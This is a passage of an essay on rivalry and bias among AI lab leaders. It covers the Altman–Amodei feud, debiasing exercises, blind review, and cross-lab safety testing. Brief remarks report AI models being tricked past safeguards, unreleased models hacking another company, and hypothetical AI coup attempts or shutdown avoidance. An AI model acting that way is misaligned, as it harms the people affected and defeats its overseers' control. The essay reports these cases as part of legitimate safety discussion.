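Relations got worse. Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, another OpenAI executive, of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad feedback about him, which they denied. In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another in writing, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of using bureaucratic processes to get her way. She rebutted the review point by point. These reviews are about the closest thing in the record to private assessments of a rival, but they assess conduct and management rather than the quality of anyone's safety research.

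When Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, he wrote a memo contrasting companies that hope to do good by selling products with companies that work for the public good by researching the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Honest disagreement explains the memo well, and probably much of the departure too. But there were also quarrels over credit, and the people involved may not know how much the disagreement and the quarrels each contributed. Once they had founded a company on the promise of being safer than OpenAI, they also had a reason to remember the disagreement about safety more clearly than the quarrels.

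Other people have left OpenAI with a low opinion of its approach to safety. Jan Leike, who had led a team there on aligning superhuman AI, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, but he had formed this opinion at OpenAI, where he knew the work well and wasn't yet judging a rival company. He still had an interest in the matter, since his team had been competing for resources.

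### The feud of 2026

By 2026 the two companies were competing for customers, government contracts and investors, and their leaders insulted each other openly. Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts that mocked putting adverts in a chatbot, as OpenAI had decided to do. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" and said OpenAI would never run adverts in the way the campaign depicted. At a summit in New Delhi in February, India's prime minister and the technology leaders raised their joined hands for a photograph, but Altman and Amodei, who were next to each other, touched elbows instead.

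This is good evidence that they dislike each other, but it has little to do with alignment. It's also unclear how much of the hostility is marketing. The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside Anthropic talk of presenting it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies. A company with this strategy would gain from disparaging its competitors whatever its leaders believed.

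The leaked memo is more informative because Amodei wrote it for his own staff. He wrote it on 27 February, after OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon and the government said it was declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". He also called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", meaning that its safeguards were largely for show.

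That phrase is a very harsh verdict on a rival's safety measures. Amodei's criticism was harsher in front of his staff than it usually is in public, so it probably wasn't just a public tactic. However, a memo to a whole company is only partly private, and Amodei needed his employees to believe that Anthropic had been right to refuse a deal that OpenAI accepted.

The day after the leak, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone. He said he had written it on a difficult day and that it didn't reflect his careful or considered views. Anger can distort a person's judgement briefly, whereas the narrow claim is about a lasting bias that the person doesn't notice. The apology suggests that Amodei noticed the distortion, at least once he had calmed down and the memo was public. But he apologised for the tone, so it's unclear how much of the criticism he still believed.

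OpenAI's response suggests that some of the criticism was fair. Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit limits on domestic surveillance to its contract. It would have had less reason to do so if the original safeguards had been as strong as it first said. Altman also said that the government should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and should offer it the same terms. Both steps would have helped a competitor that had just lost a contract to him, though calling for them also helped him answer the charge of opportunism.

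Amodei's harshest known judgement of a rival's safety measures was partly right, and he partly withdrew it. To show that it was biased, one would have to compare it with how he would have judged the same contract if a friendlier company had signed it. The race explains why OpenAI took the contract, but not the insults. The two companies also sincerely disagreed about what a supplier may demand from an elected government.

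### Cases of cooperation

The same leaders have often cooperated. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for safety. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating the most powerful models within about five weeks, and that all three wanted outsiders to test such models before release. Altman publicly praised Hassabis's plan, and so did even Musk, who had once been alarmed by DeepMind. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called it "excellent".

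Clark praised Hassabis's plan even though it differed from the one proposed by Amodei, Anthropic's own chief executive. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from the start, to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government, with reviews that would be voluntary at first. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies. If rivalry had badly distorted Clark's judgement, he could easily have called voluntary reviews too weak.

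But praise can be as tactical as an insult. The big companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle complicated certification, and critics fear that such rules would protect these companies from smaller competitors. Leaders can easily praise a proposal that would also benefit their own companies. The plans also deal with policy, and the leaders might agree about who should test a model while each still thinks poorly of the others' methods for making it safe.

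Some friendly acts have a less obvious commercial explanation. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel with no clear gain to himself, and he urged donors to give money to Christiano even though he thought Christiano's main plan wouldn't work. These cases show that leaders can help a competitor even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage, though Yudkowsky's opinion of Christiano's plan did not improve.

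### Why famous quarrels are a poor guide

Most of these episodes concern who should build powerful AI, who should control it and who should get the credit. They show leaders competing hard and fearing what others would do with power. They contain little evidence of how leaders judge one another's alignment research, apart from scattered comments such as Yudkowsky's opinion of other people's schemes in 2013 and Amodei's remark about safety theatre. A leader could judge alignment papers fairly and still behave as Musk, Altman and Amodei did.

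The heads of large companies are also a poor group to generalise from. They have far more money and power at stake than the head of a small research group, and people who found AI companies may be unusually competitive. Their employees do most of the detailed reading of rivals' research, so researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI might judge one another's papers fairly even if Amodei and Altman were strongly biased against each other. A joint evaluation would depend more on the researchers than on the two heads.

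Famous quarrels are a biased sample too. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders pass 200 judgements on rivals in a year, of which 20 are contemptuous and 180 are polite or neutral. If a contemptuous judgement has a 30% chance of becoming public and any other has a 2% chance, the public will hear about six contemptuous judgements and fewer than four others. More than 60% of the publicly known judgements would then be contemptuous, although the true share is 10%. Lawsuits add to the bias, because each side picks out the messages that make the other look worst.

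The sample can also mislead in the other direction, by missing the kind of unfairness described in the narrow claim. Journalists look for insults and lawyers look for broken promises, but this unfairness may produce neither. A director can decide not to read a competitor's paper, leave its author off a list of speakers or tell a funder that the result is weaker than it looks, all without losing her temper or writing anything that someone would have a reason to leak.

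## Whether individuals can correct for their own rivalry

A director who leaves a rival's paper unread may be the only person able to notice that she has been unfair. Several writers have suggested ways for people in her position to notice their own bias, mostly in essays and one popular book. Nobody seems to have tested these exercises on researchers judging a real rival. Some closely resemble methods that psychologists have tested on other biases, while others rely only on introspection.

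### Exercises that rely on introspection

The simplest exercise is for a director to imagine the news that a rival has solved the problem, including the name of the other group's leader and the colleagues offering congratulations. She writes down the first thing she feels, then imagines the same news about someone she doesn't compete with. If she looks for a flaw in the rival's result but is glad about the other one, she needs to read the rival's papers especially carefully.

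This exercise has no obvious inventor. Yudkowsky came close to proposing it in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* with his remark about AGI researchers and headlines, but he didn't recommend picturing the headlines on purpose.

A pang of disappointment shows only that the director wants to win, and she could feel nothing and still mark the paper down.

Yudkowsky proposed a longer exercise in *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008). People first admit to themselves which idea frightens them. They then assume it is true, without arguing against it, and work out in detail what they would do. They weigh the evidence only after that. Someone afraid of being laid off, for example, would calculate how long their savings would last and look at the local job market before estimating how likely they were to lose the job.

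The director would suppose that the rival detector works, then list which of her own results would still be useful, what her staff could do next and what she would tell her funder. She might realise that her group is the best one to test the detector on harder systems, and she would then have less to fear from concluding that it works.

Imagining that the detector works should make the probability that it does easier to estimate, without changing it. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Leave a Line of Retreat*, a later reposting of the essay, couldn't see how asking someone to visualise an alternate reality was a good argument, but Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as one. A more serious problem is that imagining the loss of her grants and staff might leave the director more frightened than before. Yudkowsky says that people usually cope with bad news better than they expect to, though he admits that the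 exercise takes effort and honesty. The nearest evidence for the exercise comes from Menon and colleagues, who found that writing about a valued quality made participants less defensive about colleagues' ideas, but those participants didn't have to face any bad news.

In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Dai advises people to make a habit of asking themselves and others which risks they may be overlooking, dismissing or playing down. Dai did this in the comments, listing the risks of writing about neglected ideas, with a precaution for most of them, and asking readers what was missing. One risk was being the first to discuss an idea and then developing it less vigorously than someone else would have, which could slow everyone down. Dai had found no precaution against that. The director runs the same risk if other people have left detectors to her because she has worked on them for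 seven years.

The habit concerns the dangers of one's own plans, so the director would have to adapt it by asking which strengths of the rival's work she isn't mentioning. Asking someone else would also help. One person who replied to Dai thought that this worked well among friends but that friends may all think alike. The same person had mostly come to regret asking in public, because readers took it as a sign that the project was especially risky rather than especially well examined.

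The newest suggestion comes from John, one of the readers who discussed Ngo's *What just happened?* in 2026. Whenever he notices that he is drawn to mainstream prestige or power, his trained reaction is "IT'S A TRAP!" To copy him, a person would choose a feeling to watch for in advance, such as pleasure at how good a conclusion would make them look, and practise stopping to recheck the conclusion whenever they notice that feeling. John thinks this is teachable in principle, but that in practice people may have to learn it the hard way.

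The alarm is badly suited to rivalry. When the director dismisses the detector, she feels rigorous rather than drawn towards prestige, so the alarm doesn't go off. If the detector is fashionable, the alarm may go off when she is tempted to praise it, giving her a principled reason to reject a good result. Jan, who argued with John, also doubted that watching one's own thoughts is reliable.

### Asking how one would treat an ally

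In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), the writer Julia Galef contrasts soldiers, who defend what they already believe, with scouts, who want to see what is there. She offers several thought experiments that people can use to tell which they are being. In the double standard test, which Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) calls obvious but underused, people ask whether they are judging others by a standard they wouldn't apply to themselves. In the selective sceptic test, they ask how credible they would find the evidence if it supported the other side. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* describes the second test as a variation on the first, and people judging a rival's result can combine the two by asking whether they would accept it from an ally.

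Suppose the other group announces a second trial of its detector, this time on 40 AI systems, of which 20 have learned on their own to hide something. Before the results come out, the director writes down that she will call the trial a success if the detector flags at least 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags no more than two of the other 20. She thinks it has a 60% chance of doing this if the method works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. She also lists the flaws that would make her discount a success.

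The detector finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags two. By her own figures, this result is six times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. If the first paper left her at odds of 4 to 19 that the method works, as it should have, her odds are now 24 to 19, a probability of 56%.

But when she reads the paper, she sees that all 40 systems were small, a flaw that wasn't on her list. It seems so serious to her that she is inclined to treat the result as only one and a half times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. That would put her odds that the method works at 6 to 19, or 24%.

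She then imagines that the same paper came from a former student who is exactly as careful as the rival group. She has to hold carefulness fixed because she could reasonably trust a careful friend more than a careless competitor. She decides that she would have called the size of the systems a limitation and still treated the result as four times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. That gives odds of 16 to 19, or a probability of 46%.

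An imagined verdict is easy to fake, so she looks for one she actually gave. Her own group's last paper also used small systems, and she told her funder it was strong evidence. She also asks what she would have said if the detector had found only five of the 20. If she would have called that result decisive, she can't now say that small systems tell us almost nothing.

The ally test shows that she used two standards, but not which one is right. Small systems may really be a fatal flaw, and if so she should stay near 24% and correct what she told her funder. Her earlier list is a warning that she thought of this flaw only after learning who had succeeded. But a late objection can still be a good one, and a reader who ignored every flaw she hadn't predicted would be easy to fool.

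### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a question very like the selective sceptic test. In one of its two experiments, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read research on whether it deters murder. The experimenters asked some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first, perhaps because people who are told to be fair think they already are.

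The other experiment tested how people check an impression of someone's personality, which they often do by looking for signs that they are right. Telling people to consider the opposite helped there too. In both experiments, materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also helped, even without the instruction. The two experiments had 150 participants in total, so the evidence is useful but limited.

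These results support asking what one would have said if the detector had failed. They support the ally test less directly, because Lord and colleagues' participants imagined a different result rather than a different author. The participants also had strong opinions about capital punishment, but their careers didn't depend on the answer.

Considering the opposite can also work for experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. The director could treat her first verdict as an anchor and list reasons why 24% might be too low before she repeats it to anyone.

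### Expecting to explain oneself

People might also judge more fairly if they know they will have to justify their verdict. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research and found that this helps only under particular conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares how they reasoned and whose views they don't know. Tetlock added in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that they must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have said before. He said that most kinds of accountability don't improve judgement.

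*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes one of the experiments behind this conclusion, in which 325 people wrote down their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and others believed their answers were anonymous. Scorers rated the complexity of each response from 1 to 7, giving a low score to someone who saw only one side of an issue and a higher score to someone who saw several and related them to one another.

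| Who the person expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people think in more complex ways only if they hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know the listener's views. Once they had taken a position, it made their thinking simpler, as they looked for reasons they were right. People who knew the listener's politics took positions closer to the listener's, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, these people averaged about 5.5 for a liberal listener and 4.4 for a conservative one, compared with 4.8 for people who answered to nobody.

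To use this, the director would, before opening the paper, ask a researcher she respects, whose opinion of the detector she doesn't know, to hear her assessment next week. Explaining it to her own staff would be much less useful, because she knows what they hope to hear. It may also be too late, since the people in the experiment became defensive about positions they had taken a few minutes earlier, and she has been defending hers for seven years. The method would work best for her on a new kind of result that she has never discussed in public.

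More complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a review by Tetlock and Mellers written for American intelligence agencies, reports mixed evidence on whether accountability improves accuracy. In some of the studies it cites, accountability improved people's probability estimates and made them pay more attention to evidence against their views. In others, it made them more defensive and more willing to keep investing in a failing plan.

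### Training, intelligence and the blind spot

According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Galef came to think that telling people to avoid confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what they already believe) doesn't work, even with good explanations and plenty of examples. More elaborate training has done better. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people received a single training session, either playing a computer game that gave them practice and feedback on their own biases or watching an instructional video. The biases included confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The corresponding figures for the videos were both about 19%.

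People might do well on such tests only because they know they are being tested for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They studied 290 graduate students who took the training either before or after solving a business case, depending on their timetables, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Students who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which fitted their initial hypothesis.

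This is the best evidence that training can change decisions outside the laboratory, but many trained students still chose badly, and none of them had to admit that a competitor was right. The director's bias had cut the weight she gave the first paper from 4 to 1.5. If training reduced that bias by 24%, the smallest reduction the games produced after two months, the weight would rise to 2.1 and her first estimate would rise only from 7% to 10%, compared with a fair reader's 17%.

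Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich described well-known biases to students and asked how prone they and other people were to each (*Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, 2012). The first of their two studies had 482 participants. Most people rated others as more biased than themselves, and those with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. This fits Jan's remark that high intelligence is no protection, though the biases studied were errors such as anchoring, not jealousy of a colleague.

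West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. A director who admits that she is as jealous as anyone may therefore judge the detector no more fairly than one who denies it.

Records can reveal what introspection misses. A voting record, for example, reminded Ngo of the downvote he blames on his fear of alienating OpenAI. The director could keep a similar record of every paper she reads, with her verdict and main reason. If after a year she found that she had called the use of small systems a fatal flaw in six of eight papers by rivals and one of eight by friends, she would have a specific pattern to explain rather than just a feeling.

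### Too much self-doubt

A director who takes all this advice may start correcting for a bias she doesn't have. Suppose three results about a rival's method come out, and each is only one and a half times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. If she starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the method works, she should end up at about 15%. If she assumes that her low opinion must be jealousy and counts each result as four times as likely, she will reach 77% and may send her staff to work on a method that probably fails. She would be as wrong as the biased director who stayed at 15% when the evidence justified 77%.

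The ally test offers some protection because it can clear her of bias. If she would have rejected the same paper from a friend, and her records support this, she has no reason to change her verdict. John's alarm has no such stopping point, and neither does asking what one is playing down, since a conscientious person can always think of something else. Yudkowsky guards against the problem by separating his fear of an idea from his estimate of how likely it is to be true. He says that some ideas frighten him even though he believes they are false, and that imagining such an idea doesn't mean secretly believing it.

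When a test does suggest bias, it is usually more sensible to look again at the evidence than to move halfway towards the rival's view. According to Quillette, Darwin spent two years on the objection that natural selection couldn't explain traits that make an animal less likely to survive. He neither dismissed the objection nor gave up his theory, and he arrived at the idea of sexual selection, in which such traits spread because they help animals win mates. The director can't spend two years on every paper, but she could ask the other group for its data or run the detector on one larger system.

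Constant self-suspicion can also damage the work. Matuschak's *The Scout Mindset*, a set of notes on Galef's book, lists motivation to do something hard among the things people get from defending a belief. A director who no longer trusts her sense of what is promising may struggle to lead a project that needs years of effort. Jan makes a related point about letting the fear of extinction overrule all other motives. Jan calls this an internal dictatorship and thinks it tends to be unhealthy and a poor basis for conceptual research.

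The leaders who take up these exercises will probably be the ones who already worry about being unfair. If they qualify their opinions with "I may be biased" while more confident rivals give firm verdicts, funders and younger researchers may well follow the rivals even when the rivals are wrong. The director can reduce this risk by telling funders and researchers what she found in the paper and how she would have judged it if a friend had written it, and leaving out her worries about her own character.

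## Whether commitments, blind review and outside checks help

The director can skip any of these exercises, and is most likely to when a rival's paper has upset her. An organisation can set up arrangements that don't depend on her mood. It can commit in advance to how it will treat a rival, hide authors' names on papers, have opponents design tests together, or let someone else decide. Hardly anyone has tested these arrangements on alignment researchers judging real rivals, so much of the case for them depends on which part of the bias they would interrupt.

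### Promising in advance to help a rival

The best-known commitment of this kind is the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

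A promise like this could help even if every leader judged the others fairly. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team could have taken full precautions if its proud competitor had bound itself to help instead of threatening to overtake it.

But the clause restrains what OpenAI does after it has judged a rival, and doesn't correct the judgement. Someone first has to decide that the rival has good values, is careful and is close to success. Suppose a fair-minded board member is 90% sure of the first, 80% sure of the second and 80% sure of the third. If the three are independent, she puts the chance that all of them hold at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%. A colleague who is ten points less sure of each gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 39%, and sees no reason to stop competing, so a modest bias on each question can keep the promise from applying.

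The Charter doesn't say who would decide whether to stand aside for a rival. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers OpenAI's 2025 restructuring a loss for the public, points out that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This gives the clause some legal weight if standing aside for a rival is a safety question, but OpenAI has not said publicly what it thinks "safety and security" covers. Nearly all of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to judge a rival the better choice are also responsible for OpenAI's own success.

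OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, in late 2022 OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT within two weeks of hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. This didn't violate the clause, since neither company was close to AGI, but it shows how OpenAI treated a safety-conscious competitor when the clause didn't apply.

The clause's standing in late 2026 is unclear. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. The restructuring removed the cap. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware still require the company to adopt the Charter, so the clause still formally exists. But Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*. He expected periods in which OpenAI would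 need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which a company can do without giving up its competitive position.

Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. Five months later, Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm that it stood by the clause and explain how it would carry it out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared safety standards and credited competition with driving progress and helping prevent a concentration of power. A company could believe all of that and still honor the clause, but it would be unlikely to write this way if it were preparing people for its withdrawal from the competition.

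The wording also suits a situation where one project is clearly ahead. When several companies are within a few months of each other, each can say that nobody else is close to building AGI before it does.

A promise to stop competing could also cause legal trouble. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). But those talks seem to have concerned cooperation on safety, and an exemption proposed in Congress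 would cover only sharing information about certain threats. Neither Lehane's position nor the exemption would obviously protect a company that dropped out to help a competitor.

OpenAI could fix the worst weakness by naming an outside judge and a measurable trigger now, before it knows which rival will be ahead, though it would still have to trust the judge.

### Publishing the beliefs behind a decision

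A company can keep a promise like the stop-and-assist clause without telling anyone how it reasons about its rivals. Ngo wants individual leaders to publish their reasoning. In *What just happened?*, he proposes that people making complicated decisions state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false. He says they should later either admit that events have disproved those beliefs or announce that their reasons have changed.

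Stating in writing what evidence would change a decision is meant to keep leaders from switching arguments to suit a conclusion they have already reached. For example, a director might write that she is staying with her own approach because she doubts that any detector developed on small AI systems will work on large ones, and that she would move half her staff to one that did. If a rival's detector then passes a test on a large system, she can still refuse to move them, but she can't pretend that she was always waiting for different evidence.

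Ngo uses Anthropic as an example. He thinks if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance AI capabilities, employees and other researchers would have found it much easier to respond when the company began advancing them. He wants such statements to come from individuals because nobody in particular has to answer for what a group says.

Nobody has measured whether this works. In the accountability experiments, people who had already taken a position became more defensive when they expected to justify it, which is one reason for caution. The director would therefore do better to commit publicly to a test, by saying what would change her mind, than to publish a verdict on the detector that she may then want to defend.

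A leader who admits that a published crux has failed may also lose standing to competitors who never published any. Jan, one of Ngo's readers, similarly remarked that people get almost no credit for steps they didn't take. Ngo hopes that a few leaders making such admissions well would make it easier for everyone else, but so far he has found few examples. He gives Christiano some credit for a retrospective on training AI with people's ratings, but finds it defensive, and says that most of the field's other influential figures have written nothing similar. As long as publishing is voluntary, the leaders with the most to explain can decline.

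### Hiding the author's name

Journals use an older remedy, which is not to tell reviewers whose work they are judging. A reviewer who doesn't know a paper is her rival's has no particular reason to feel threatened by it.

An experiment in finance provides evidence that authors' names affect peer review. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) sent out an unpublished paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name at all, and they returned 534 reviews.

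| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith, Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua, early-career researcher | 65% |

Some deference to a famous author is reasonable, because reviewers can't check everything and a good record is evidence of care. But all the reviewers had the same text, and a difference of 42 percentage points seems too large to justify by the author's name.

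The experiment demonstrates deference to status, which differs from rivalry and may even counteract it. A director might be too generous to a famous stranger and too harsh on a famous competitor. Hiding the names would remove both errors and would probably help newcomers most, since the paper did worse with an unknown author's name than with no name.

One idea for alignment is to hold competitions in which assessors compare two anonymous research proposals, asking which has the better answer to each possible safety problem. The winners would earn standing from judges who didn't know who they were. Judging each problem separately might also help, because assessors would have to say where a proposal fails instead of giving a general impression.

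Blind review may not hide who wrote a paper in a small field. Suppose a director is reviewing a paper about detectors that any of five groups could have written, one of them her rival. She starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the rival wrote it. The paper uses a set of test systems that the rival is eight times as likely to use as each of the other groups, so her odds rise to 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. If she would take eight points off a paper she knew was the rival's, and she marks this one down in proportion to her suspicion, she still takes off more than five points. If the group has already posted the paper online, she can look up who wrote it.

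Reviewers may be worse than they think at identifying anonymous authors. Le Goues and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who had written the papers. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess, and reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often but no more accurately. Those conferences drew on much larger fields than alignment, so anonymity would probably be harder to preserve in alignment.

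Blind review would leave two problems even if it hid every author's identity. Reviewers can still see a paper's approach, so a director who has spent seven years arguing against that approach can be unfair to the paper without knowing who wrote it. People competing for the same reward may also be unfair to competitors they can't identify, as some reviewers were in the art exhibition experiment.

Hiding the author's name also hides the group's record, which a reader may have good reason to weigh. As a compromise, the director could write down her verdict before she learns the name, and then change it if she wishes and give her reasons. A large change would show that she was putting a lot of weight on who the author was.

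### Working with opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what evidence would settle the dispute. That agreement makes it harder for either side to demand stronger proof after seeing the result, and the other side will notice any attempt to do so.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried this with AI risk. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes eight weeks of work by 22 people. Half were worried about AI, and the other half were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. They read and discussed one another's arguments and looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%,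 while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

These figures date from when AI was far less capable, but the lack of movement is still interesting. The best question they found for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether an evaluator such as METR would show before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The institute found that the groups mostly disagreed about the long run, including how quickly the world changes and how hard it is to wipe out humanity. It did not think misunderstanding or a lack of effort explained the lack of movement.

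These people were mostly not competing for credit on the same problem, yet they hardly changed their minds. This is some evidence that lasting disagreement in AI safety needn't come from rivalry. It also shows that an adversarial collaboration may achieve little when the evidence that would settle a dispute won't arrive for decades. The method is much better suited to a dispute about whether a detector works on larger systems, because the director and her rival could run the test within months.

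Alignment researchers have also tried plain conversation. In late 2022 Conjecture, an AI company in London, invited people from other organisations to written discussions that it hoped to publish. In one of them, Christiano debated Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour, who was much more pessimistic.

Christiano and Alfour disagreed about how much AI companies would spend on alignment. Christiano predicted 5% to 50% of total investment, and Alfour 1% to 5%. But Christiano suspected that the figures wouldn't settle anything, because Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment work. Alfour agreed that this was the problem. To test their predictions, they would first have had to agree on what counts as alignment research, which is close to what they were arguing about.

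Christiano and Alfour did better on another question, where each made a prediction that events could contradict. Christiano expected that companies would see AI systems attempt something like a coup on a small scale, and that this would persuade them to slow down. Alfour thought that misbehaviour in the laboratory wouldn't persuade them, and that an AI wouldn't attempt a coup in earnest until it was likely to succeed. Alfour had also misunderstood parts of Christiano's plan for having AI systems supervise one another, and Christiano corrected him on the spot, which can't happen when a director reads a rival's paper alone.

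Conjecture published a disappointed assessment of the project early in 2023. Most of the people it approached wanted to take part, but many later said that their employers wouldn't let them share their views publicly. Conjecture had offered them the right to edit a transcript or veto its publication. One discussion with an OpenAI researcher took place, but Conjecture withheld it after OpenAI strongly advised against publishing it. Conjecture called this kind of discouragement harmful and paused the project. Individuals were apparently more willing to debate their opponents than their employers were to let them, which is some evidence that personal pride wasn't the main obstacle. But people who dreaded such a debate may have been glad of the excuse.

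### Letting rivals test each other's systems

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it found too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into ignoring their safeguards.

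Anthropic's report is some of the best evidence against a strong version of the narrow claim. Its researchers could have concluded that a competitor's models were less safe than their own, but they published the opposite about two of them. The arrangement may have kept them honest, though, because both companies published and each could check the other's findings against its own knowledge of its models. The tests also produced scores, which leave less room for interpretation than a paper about future systems does. And the researchers were assessing how the models behaved, so they might still have thought little of OpenAI's training methods.

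OpenAI and Anthropic considered testing each other's models regularly. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the plan in September 2026. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean broadcaster's summary of that article, gives the terms. Under a legally binding contract, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but kept none of the other's data. It is unclear whether they concluded the agreement before July, when unreleased OpenAI models hacked into another company. Both OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

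The agreement would not have applied to those models, because it covered only models already on sale. A company has good commercial reasons to keep competitors away from its unreleased systems, which are the ones that most need checking. Elon Musk nevertheless proposed that rival laboratories review one another's models before release. Altman preferred Amodei's idea of independent evaluators inside each company.

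### Giving the verdict to outsiders

Such evaluators can find problems that outside readers could hardly discover for themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, and in November METR found that the report understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated. The understatement may have come from wishful thinking, or Anthropic may just have been cautious with uncertain evidence. METR corrected a company's account of its own work, but the narrow claim is about leaders' opinions of other people's work.

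Outside reports could still reduce bias against rivals. A leader who distrusts a competitor's own claims about its precautions has less excuse to distrust a report from METR. In the earlier race example, the danger would disappear if the trailing team trusted a report that corrected its low opinion of the leading team's precautions.

For this to happen, the evaluators must be free to publish. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. When METR estimated the speed of Anthropic's progress, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but a competitor inclined to distrust Anthropic can then distrust METR's conclusion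 too.

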